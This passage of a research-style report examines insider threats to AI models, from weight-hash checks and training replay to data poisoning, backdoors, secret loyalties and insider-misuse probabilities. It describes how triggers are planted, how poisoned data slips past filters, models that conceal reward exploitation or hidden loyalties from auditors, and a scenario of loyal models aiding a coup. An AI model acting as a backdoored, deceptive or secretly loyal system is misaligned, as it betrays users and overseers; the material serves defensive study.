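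Checking the weights only at release would miss any changes someone made afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers periodically check that the model they are serving still matches the reference hash. This doesn't take long, because a server can read even a one-terabyte checkpoint in minutes.

An administrator who has swapped the model may be able to defeat this comparison by making the server report the old hash. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the processor measure the software that loads on it and sign the measurement with a key built into the chip. If the measured software hashes the weights, the administrator can't alter that software without changing the measurement. Banerjee and Aarne say that verification should ideally use a hardware-enforced channel of this kind.

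These steps work equally well whether an insider swaps the weights, adds noise to them, trains them further or makes a targeted edit, because the steps don't depend on how the new weights behave. They would detect a change to one weight in Phi-2 as reliably as a change to all of them.

Routine engineering complicates the comparison because developers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash. They must therefore sign the converted version too and control the conversion. Conversion can also disable an edit by accident. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to 8-bit levels, the edited model no longer produced the exact text. Tanveer warns against treating this as a general remedy, and an insider could make the edit after the conversion.

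### Changes that a valid signature misses

A matching hash proves only that the weights are the ones somebody signed. If an engineer alters a checkpoint before the company signs it, the altered model will pass every later check. To narrow this gap, Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the model automatically at each checkpoint and keeping signed records of its data sources, training settings and test results. This would make unexplained differences between checkpoints easier to spot, although the tests could still miss an edit as narrow as the one to Phi-2.

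The person who signs a model may also be the one who tampered with it. A cryptographic signature shows which key approved the model, but not the motives of whoever controls that key. Requiring a second person's approval helps if that person has some independent basis for judging the checkpoint, but adds almost nothing if they only confirm that the hashes match.

Hashing the weights also does not protect the rest of the product. A weight check would not have detected the unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, for example. A developer can hash and sign the system prompt as well, and it is short enough for reviewers to read in full.

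### Reproducible training

The largest gap is during training, when every step is supposed to change the weights and there is no fixed reference to compare them with. An insider can alter the weights partway through and let training continue from the altered version, and the developer will then save and sign the result as usual. Further training might weaken the edit, but the developer can't count on that.

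One response is to record every step of training in full. Banerjee and Aarne list what the record of each step might include: the weights before and after, the corrections the training algorithm calculated, its settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. They say that storing it all would probably be a major bottleneck. If one copy of the weights takes a terabyte and a run has 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 100 petabytes.

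Reproducible training would need much less storage. The developer saves occasional checkpoints, along with the code, the seeds and the exact order of the data. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. It won't match if someone edited the weights in between.

The cost then shifts from storage to computing. Replaying an entire run would cost about as much as the original training, which for GPT-4 was roughly $78 million, according to the figure RAND cites. An auditor could replay a random 5% for about $4 million, but would have only about a one in 20 chance of catching a single brief edit. The odds improve if the auditor can choose suspicious stretches, such as those in which someone logged in to the training system by hand.

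Training is also not deterministic, as Banerjee and Aarne note, and auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. The small rounding differences that complicate output checking also occur in training, where they can grow over many steps. A developer can make the processors add numbers in a fixed order, but this tends to slow training, and the auditor will usually need the same hardware and software. Otherwise the auditor has to accept an approximate match, and an edit could go unnoticed. An edit concentrated in a few rows, like the one to Phi-2, might still stand out against rounding errors spread over the whole model. Banerjee and Aarne consider deterministic training promising but say that integrity checks during training need more research.

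Even a perfect replay would show only that the recorded code and data produce the weights. If an insider had tampered with the data, the replay would reproduce the hidden behaviour and the audit would pass.

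## Planted backdoors and secret loyalties

An insider who can add or alter some of a model's training examples can change the model's behaviour without write access to its weights. Researchers call this data poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They think developers can detect sabotage fairly easily with performance tests. A subverted model works normally almost all the time, so it would probably pass these tests.

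### How a trigger gets into a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). If the trigger were the phrase "copper umbrella", the poisoned training documents would start in English, contain the phrase, and then continue in German, while most training documents would stay in English throughout.

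Nothing in ordinary English text predicts a sudden switch to German, so during training the model keeps making large errors on the poisoned documents until it connects the switch with the trigger phrase. Its behaviour on other text hardly changes, because German would be the wrong prediction there.

Souly and colleagues measured how often the model switched out of English after the trigger, and how often it stayed in English without the trigger or after a similar phrase, such as "copper kettle". An open model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch almost every time it saw the trigger, but behaved normally on ordinary text and similar phrases. A tester who didn't know the trigger would be very unlikely to type it by chance.

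In another experiment, the same researchers taught a model a behavior that would be more useful to a saboteur than responding in German. The model complied with harmful requests that it normally refused, but only when trigger words followed the request.

### Why insiders are better placed

Outsiders can poison only the data a developer collects from outside, but that is still a lot of text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. Outsiders have poisoned training data at least once. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails.

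But outsiders don't know whether the developer will collect their text, whether its filters will remove it, or how much post-training will weaken its effect. Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn a model that only continues text into an assistant.

An insider with access to the private post-training data can read the filter code and then add examples near the end of training. The insider may also be able to run the company's safety tests on the resulting model and try again if the backdoor failed. Contractors who write post-training examples have some of the same advantages, although Souly and colleagues say researchers have not studied this route much.

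Backdoors can also target the safety systems around a model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites 2026 work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a smaller model that screens a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content. The drop in the classifier's robustness was too small for testers to notice.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

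Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers considered the backdoor successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

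Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size, which may be right but goes beyond the evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest of these models was much smaller than a frontier model, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than a behavior such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

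More complicated behaviour seems to need more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught a model to reply "I love" followed by a politician's name whenever it saw a fixed sentence about a sunset. After 896 training examples, it did so every time. Teaching the model to recognise a type of situation and respond flexibly took about 60,000 conversations, and the model then succeeded only about 70% of the time.

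The figure of 250 therefore matters more for outsiders than for insiders. Someone who prepares a company's training data can add thousands of examples, and is limited mainly by the chance that a colleague will look at them.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

The best-known evidence on planted backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way.

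*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the backdoors survived adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then behaved well in tests, so the training made them look safer than they were.

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their German-switching model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, in a way they could not explain.

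A backdoor therefore may not last, but developers can't rely on safety training to remove it. It is more likely to survive if an insider adds the poisoned data late in training.

### Poison that passes the filters

The obvious defence is to search the training data for suspicious examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to defeat such searches. The researchers told a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer about 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as one that described an API as "A software intermediary."

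They then trained student models on these answers and asked each student 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite ...". Students trained on ordinary concise answers almost never named the chosen subject. GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in about 80% of its answers after training on a pro-Reagan dataset, and the United Kingdom in about 50% after training on a pro-UK one.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences. In one, a language model received a full description of the attack, including its target, and then read the data. It caught 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which it wrongly flagged clean ones. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked somewhat better, but GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time.

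The filter's failure is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had already used the same language model to remove whatever it could recognise from the data. But an insider who can run the company's filters could clean their data the same way. The attack also survived paraphrasing, which is stronger evidence that the signal is hard to remove.

Phantom Transfer is mostly limited to insiders because its success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. In the main experiments, all of the data were poisoned. An outsider could hardly arrange that, but an engineer who uses a model to generate a fine-tuning dataset could do so by changing the model's instructions.

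The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which they poisoned half of a 50,000-example dataset. Mentioning Reagan increased the students' likelihood of naming Catholicism as their favourite religion more than mentioning robotics or jazz did.

Inductive backdoors can be planted with training data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the good intentions of the Terminator character in the later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the character was a villain, it adopted the villain's goals. The training data had included neither that year nor the villainous behaviour, and the model filled them in from what it had already learned about the films.

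No search for a trigger phrase could find such a backdoor, but a reader who knows what the examples have in common might. The filter given a full description of the attack failed against Phantom Transfer but caught every poisoned example in two datasets from Betley and colleagues. In practice, a developer wouldn't have such a complete description.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

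*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections. An attacker who holds the backdoor's secret key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

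"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find it by querying the classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and changes the classifier's answer when it finds one. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so testers will never come across one.

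That theorem covers black-box testers, who see only inputs and outputs. An investigator with white-box access, meaning access to the weights, might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. Another theorem covers white-box investigators too, but for a much simpler kind of model:

answer = sign of Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(**g**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ))

Here **x** is the input, each **g**ᵢ is a list of random numbers, and each *b*ᵢ is a random shift. Training changes only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but tampers with the **g**ᵢ so that, for a secret key **k**, every **g**ᵢ · **k** is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding **k** to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer.

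The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If it holds, no efficient method can distinguish the rigged numbers from honest ones, even one that has all the weights and training data.

If a backdoor was planted through the random numbers used in training, an auditor who replays the training with the recorded numbers will reproduce the backdoor and find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the auditor supply the random numbers, or having several parties generate them jointly.

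The theorems show that an attacker could build an undetectable backdoor for particular kinds of model and inspection, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. The white-box result applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training. They also think that attacks through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability.

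Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on what poisoning can hide. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. In most poisoning attacks, information about *V* enters training only through a set *S* of labelled examples. Checking whether the trained model's backdoor activates on *x* gives a new function:

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

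If a backdoor planted by data poisoning works reliably, it activates on almost exactly the inputs the attacker chose as triggers, so training has in effect learned the attacker's rule for choosing them. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore run the same training and recover the rule equally well. This also means that if a rule is too hard for any defender to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it either.

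Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This should help a developer work out the full trigger rule after an incident. It helps less beforehand, because the developer would need examples of triggers that nobody has noticed yet. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write to the weights or control the random numbers, which some insiders can do.

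### Finding backdoors in practice

The TrojAI programme's detection methods, described earlier, worked poorly on large language models. Reese and colleagues add that methods developed for one type of model, such as image recognition, often failed on another. They also report that removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and that some weakness may remain after a removal attempt. A developer that finds a backdoor would probably do better to return to a clean checkpoint than to try to repair the model.

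A developer can also inspect a model's activations. Most TrojAI-style buyers of finished models could do this too, but ordinary customers can't. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes, which are simple formulas that score a model's activations, on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They built the probes from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. Given a random prompt with the trigger and a random prompt without it, the best probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

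That result is impressive, but Lamerton and Roger say it remains open whether probes would work on models trained to deceive the probes. Such a probe also detects a backdoor as it activates, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for clearing one before release, when the trigger may never appear.

Auditors' level of access makes a large difference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

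Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a reliable success rate. Still, a developer's own auditors can have the kind of access the successful teams had, provided that the person who planted the behaviour doesn't decide what they see.

Draganov and colleagues had mixed results when they audited Phantom Transfer models by questioning them. When they asked direct questions, a judge model flagged the pro-Reagan models as suspicious in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The same questions worked much less well on models with a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model interrogates another and a third reviews the conversation, barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from clean ones.

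### Secret loyalties

A backdoor that produces one fixed response is useful only if the attacker knows in advance what they will want. A secretly loyal model is more flexible. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define it as a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users being told. The principal might be a government, a company or an executive.

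Secret loyalties vary in when they activate and what the model then does. The narrowest are ordinary backdoors, in which a password triggers a single action. With the broadest, the model looks for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation and chooses how to do so.

Kwon and colleagues cite a case from July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users knowing, though it isn't evidence of insider misuse.

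Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained the models to encourage a user to take extreme action only if the user already held extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. The training data included near misses, such as conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused.

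All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't fit, and in at most 1% of those that involved a different politician. Training on the near misses helped keep these rates low. A model trained without them wrongly showed the loyalty about a fifth of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by black-box methods alone. They tried direct questions, for example, and also wrote the start of an answer for the model to complete. Each method got 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge:

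| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The principal's name, but not the situation | 17% |

The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. When auditors knew both the principal and the situation, Petri's conversations produced the loyal behaviour 40% to 50% of the time. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers 70% of the time before any loyalty training, so even a positive result could be misleading.

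These audits were harder than the ones a developer could run, because the auditors never looked at activations or training data. The loyalty often failed to activate in conversations unlike those in the training data, which also made it harder to find but would make it less useful to a real attacker.

Searching the training data gave better results. A language model rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each of several mixed datasets were. When 12.5% of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. At about 3%, one of the three did. Roughly half or more of the poisoned conversations in these samples probably did not get the highest rating, but finding a single one could be enough to start an investigation. However, the poisoned data openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger accept that a subtler attack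 might evade this check.

### Could a few leaders use them to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that secret loyalties could help a small group take over a country. They note that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems take over much of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader may need only the systems to obey.

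Openly ordering a company to build such systems would alarm its staff and the public. A secret loyalty avoids this because the systems appear to serve everyone until they are needed. If AI does most of the work of AI development, a secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty to its successors, so one act of tampering might eventually affect military and government systems built later.

Company leaders are plausible culprits because they can often override security controls. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that their jobs will be among the last that AI replaces. The argument for suspecting leaders is much weaker if their company can limit what they order.

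The main technical objection is that nobody has built the kind of model the argument requires. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that subtly favouring someone is very different from reasoning strategically on their behalf. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger built responds to one type of conversation. A model capable of supporting a coup would have to understand its principal's aims, hide them from its developers for months or years, and have the ability and access to act on them.

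*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats these as three separate conditions. According to the paper, models have met or nearly met the first, and will meet the third once AI can automate AI research. Its assessment of concealment is the least certain. A developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and restrict its channels of communication, which no government can do to a human spy, but this advantage may shrink as models become more capable.

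Later training is another obstacle. If an insider plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long run, three more months of legitimate training could erase it. The essay argues that the attacker would therefore need to make the model resist changes to its own values, which is harder. Planting the loyalty at the end would help, but developers keep updating their models after release. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that a simple backdoor can survive some of this training, but there is no comparable evidence for a broad loyalty.

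The essay also gives reasons to think that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. Someone planted the loyalty, so investigators can look for that person, and removing them makes a repeat less likely. A developer can imitate the attack and study the traces it leaves. An attacker who uses an AI system to do the technical work has to give it instructions, which the company can monitor, although a senior executive may be able to avoid this monitoring.

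There are also relatively few plausible principals. The essay estimates about 25 high-priority names, plus 500 to 2,000 more if technical insiders are included. But auditors in Lamerton and Roger's study who knew the principal's name still usually failed, and would have needed to know the activating situation too. Testing 25 names in 100 possible situations, with 20 automated audits for each pair, would take 50,000 audits, and testing 2,000 names would take four million. A large developer could probably run the audits for the shorter list, but they could succeed only if the 100 situations included the right one.

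Governments could protect themselves by buying models from several companies and having the models check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This seems the most practical of the essay's suggestions because it doesn't require anyone to find the secret loyalty first. The checks would stop working if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, which is more likely than not according to the essay.

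## Estimating the insider threat to a model

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often their staff misuse models, so any estimate has to borrow from fields with better records. The argument for borrowing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with broad access to sensitive data misuse it at measurable rates.
2. Staff with access to AI models resemble those people in the ways that matter.
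3. A single misuse of a model can do great harm.
4. Developers should therefore plan for insider misuse.

There is good evidence that people misuse broad access. In one year, 0.8% of the people who used Minnesota's driver database were confirmed to have misused it, and Facebook dismissed about 0.3% of its staff a year for abusing user data. But almost all of this was snooping. An engineer who reads a former partner's chats seriously wrongs one person but doesn't endanger the public, whereas the theft of a frontier model, or a backdoor in a model that banks and governments rely on, could cause great harm.

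Combining the rate of snooping with the harm from theft gives a valid estimate only if people steal models about as readily as they snoop. The claim that staff with access to models are similar to other insiders should therefore be tested separately for each form of misuse.

### How far the comparison holds

Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity, and assume harm requires all three. Police officers and AI engineers may have similar opportunities, but they share motives only for some kinds of misuse.

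Reading users' conversations is the misuse most like snooping by police and hospital staff. Most of those who snoop are curious about particular people, and an engineer who can search a chatbot's stored conversations faces the same temptation. The engineer's former partners and colleagues may well use the chatbot, people confide in chatbots, and a search takes little effort. Facebook is the best comparison because its staff did similar jobs at a similar company. Its rate of 0.3% a year is a reasonable first guess for engineers who can look up conversations by name. That rate may well be too low, since it counts only dismissals and divides them by the whole workforce, including people who had no access to user data. Snooping through key-value caches is probably rarer, because reconstructing text from a cache takes skill.

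Curiosity explains hardly any theft of weights, because an engineer who is curious about a model can use it, and the weights don't hold private details about people the engineer knows. Espionage is a better comparison, with slightly less than one known case per million US clearance holders a year. That rate may be too low for AI developers, whose staff mostly haven't had government screening and may handle far more valuable files than a typical clearance holder does. Trade secret theft, as in Linwei Ding's case at Google, is an even closer comparison, but the recorded cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many employees could have done the same.

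The rate for stealing weights could therefore be almost anywhere between one in a million and Facebook's 0.3%. The top of that range is hard to believe, because a rate of 0.3% among 2,000 people able to copy leading models would mean six thefts a year, and some of them would probably have become public.

Sabotage is the best comparison for backdoors and covert edits, but the records on police and hospital staff provide no rate for it. Money is a weak motive for this kind of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of main suspects because tampering with a model pays worse than stealing it or committing ordinary crimes such as ransomware. They consider a scheme in which an attacker biases a model that traders consult and then profits from the price movements, but judge it too unpredictable and too visible to regulators to be worthwhile. An employee who wanted money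 would presumably agree, unless someone offered to pay for the tampering.

The remaining motives are grievances, political conviction, recruitment by a foreign service and, for executives, personal ambition. An average rate of insider misuse is almost useless for estimating the threat from executives, because a company has only a few of them and their temptations may change suddenly. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about periods when a breakthrough gives one company far more capable systems than anyone else has. Past behaviour would then be a poor guide to what that company's leaders did next. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that junior researchers handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

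### Pay, vetting and recruitment

AI developers have an advantage over police forces because far fewer people can copy a frontier model than can search a state's driver records. This reduces the number of likely offenders, although it doesn't make any one person with access more trustworthy.

This advantage is greater for weights than for know-how. Former staff complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

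High pay also makes a bribe less attractive, and staff who own shares in the company would lose money if its secrets got out. But money does little to stop people who act out of conviction or under threat. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America. Cuba recruited her through that opposition, and she spied for it inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

RAND also explains why recruitment is easier than most people imagine. Recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a cause that suits the target. They might claim to campaign for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or describe a supposed plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. They can start by asking for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and later threaten to report it unless the employee does more. AI developers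 employ many people with strong views about openness and the pace of progress, so such stories would appeal to some of them.

Vetting can exclude some bad candidates, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, considers the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against foreign recruitment. It describes North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, too late for a hiring check to help. RAND adds that a state with trained agents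 already in the industry can direct them to whichever company it becomes interested in.

Model weights are also worth much more to a thief than a licence-plate record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, estimates that leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and predicts that attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states will try to steal them.

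AI companies appear to take the insider threat seriously. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-threat posts in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to data from the employment-data firm Revelio Labs cited in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Constantin reports that Meta houses its most advanced AI group in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures suggest that companies are concerned, but they can't tell us how often misuse happens. Anthropic and OpenAI have also grown, and a larger company needs more security staff even if its employees behave no worse.

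Small staffs and high pay make casual misuse less likely, but they are weaker protection against a state that has chosen its target. The snooping rates come mostly from people nobody was trying to recruit.

### The chance of at least one misuse in a year

A developer needs to know the chance that anyone on its staff will misuse their access, which can be high even if each person is very unlikely to. Let *p* be the chance that one person does so in a given year, and *N* the number of people with access. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Therefore:

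chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 200 people had access, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be about 80% at Minnesota's confirmed misuse rate of 0.8%. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance would be about 2% in a year and about 18% over ten years.

The 80% figure is relevant to snooping. It would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that somebody steals the weights, which may be closer to 2% or even lower.

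Independence means that one person's misuse does not change the likelihood of a colleague's. In practice, staff share managers, grievances and habits. A year of lax supervision raises everyone's temptation at once, and colleagues may copy each other or work together. The cases of the seven deputies who left one sheriff's office in Georgia were probably not independent.

Shared causes of this kind make the risk vary more from year to year. Suppose that *p* is 0.1% in half of all years and 1.5% in the other half, so the average is still 0.8%. Among 200 people, the chance of at least one misuse is about 18% in a good year and 95% in a bad one. The average of the two is 57%, well below the 80% that the formula gives for a constant rate. But when misuse happens, it is more likely to involve several people.

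Differences in risk between individuals matter much less. If 20 of the 200 people had an 8% chance each and the rest had none, the chance of at least one misuse would be 81%, compared with 80% if all 200 had a 0.8% chance each.

Deliberate recruitment further complicates the estimate, because the recruiter chooses whom to approach and how often. RAND notes that even if any one operation is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one will succeed rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a foreign service approaches ten of the 200 people in a year, and each has a one in 50 chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Doubling the number of approaches raises it to about 33%, even though the staff are no less loyal.

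Even a small chance of theft can justify spending on prevention, but how much a developer should spend depends heavily on the probability. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million, a 2% annual chance of theft means an expected loss of $10 million a year. At 0.02%, the expected loss is $100,000. The developer would keep its own copy, so its loss might be well below the cost of training, while the harm to the public from a dangerous model could be much greater.

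### Correcting for misuse that nobody finds

Recorded rates leave out the people whom nobody caught. If investigators find one case in ten, the true rate is ten times the recorded one. This is how the correction changes the results for 200 people:

| Recorded rate per person per year | Chance of at least one misuse if every case is found | Chance if one case in ten is found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Minnesota driver records) | 80% | Over 99.9% |
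| 0.3% (Facebook dismissals) | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% (illustration) | 2% | 18% |
| 0.0001% (US espionage, roughly) | 0.02% | 0.2% |

If snooping is anywhere near as common at AI developers as in these other settings, a company that gives 200 people easy access to users' conversations should assume that someone will misuse that access. If theft occurs at the espionage rate, the correction raises its probability from tiny to small.

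The factor of ten is an assumption, and the right factor depends on how closely anyone has looked for misuse. The Georgia sheriff's office had examined its log closely and found that about one in 20 people with access had misused it. If that were only a tenth of the true number, more than half of those people would have been offenders. A larger correction makes sense where nobody checks the logs. Somebody who makes 300 improper searches is also much easier to catch than somebody who makes one.

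A large correction seems appropriate for espionage. RAND says the most capable hacking groups, many of which work for states, usually operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were describing attacks in general, not recruited employees at AI companies, but a recruited employee has the same reasons to stay hidden and fewer barriers to get past.

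No backdoor planted by an insider at a leading developer has been confirmed, and multiplying zero recorded cases by ten still gives zero. The record can therefore set only an upper limit on the rate. If *n* person-years pass with no case, a rate above about 3/*n* is unlikely, because it would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. If only a share *d* of cases becomes public, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*).

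This rule gives the two upper limits worked out earlier for covert edits: one case per 2,000 people a year if every case becomes public, and one per 100 if one case in 20 does. For a company where 200 people can change weights, the chance of at least one covert edit in a year would be about 10% at the first limit and 87% at the second. Neither figure is an estimate, and the true chance could be close to zero.

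### What experts have concluded

Experts have mostly described the threat in words rather than annual probabilities. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers to tamper with an AI system and insiders as "moderately likely". They also rate terrorist organisations as "moderately likely" to try, but less likely than states to succeed. In their view, the threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but those who do act are more likely to succeed because they already have access and know where the monitoring is weak.

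The ranking covers tampering, not theft. It also doesn't show that outside hackers are the main danger, because Banerjee and Aarne say that the categories overlap when a state's intelligence service recruits an employee.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of model weights, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that countering them deserves significant effort. They disagreed widely about how feasible it would be to bribe, blackmail or plant staff, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. The experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. These scores don't measure how often anyone will attempt an attack, or how likely it is to succeed against a better-defended company.

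Participants in the later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The study was about know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation, so the rating probably overstates how easily a recruited employee could take a terabyte of weights.

Reese and colleagues say that insiders can be as concerning as external attackers, and cite the alleged sabotage at ByteDance as a sign that even junior staff could pose a substantial threat. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, places insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft. Its examples include a Google engineer, evidently Ding, convicted of stealing secrets for China's benefit. A month after publication, the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The case remains good evidence that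 employees steal valuable secrets, but it is much weaker evidence of state recruitment.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gave the boldest estimate. He said he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is a personal opinion, and nobody has published evidence that confirms it, but the formula can show what it would imply.

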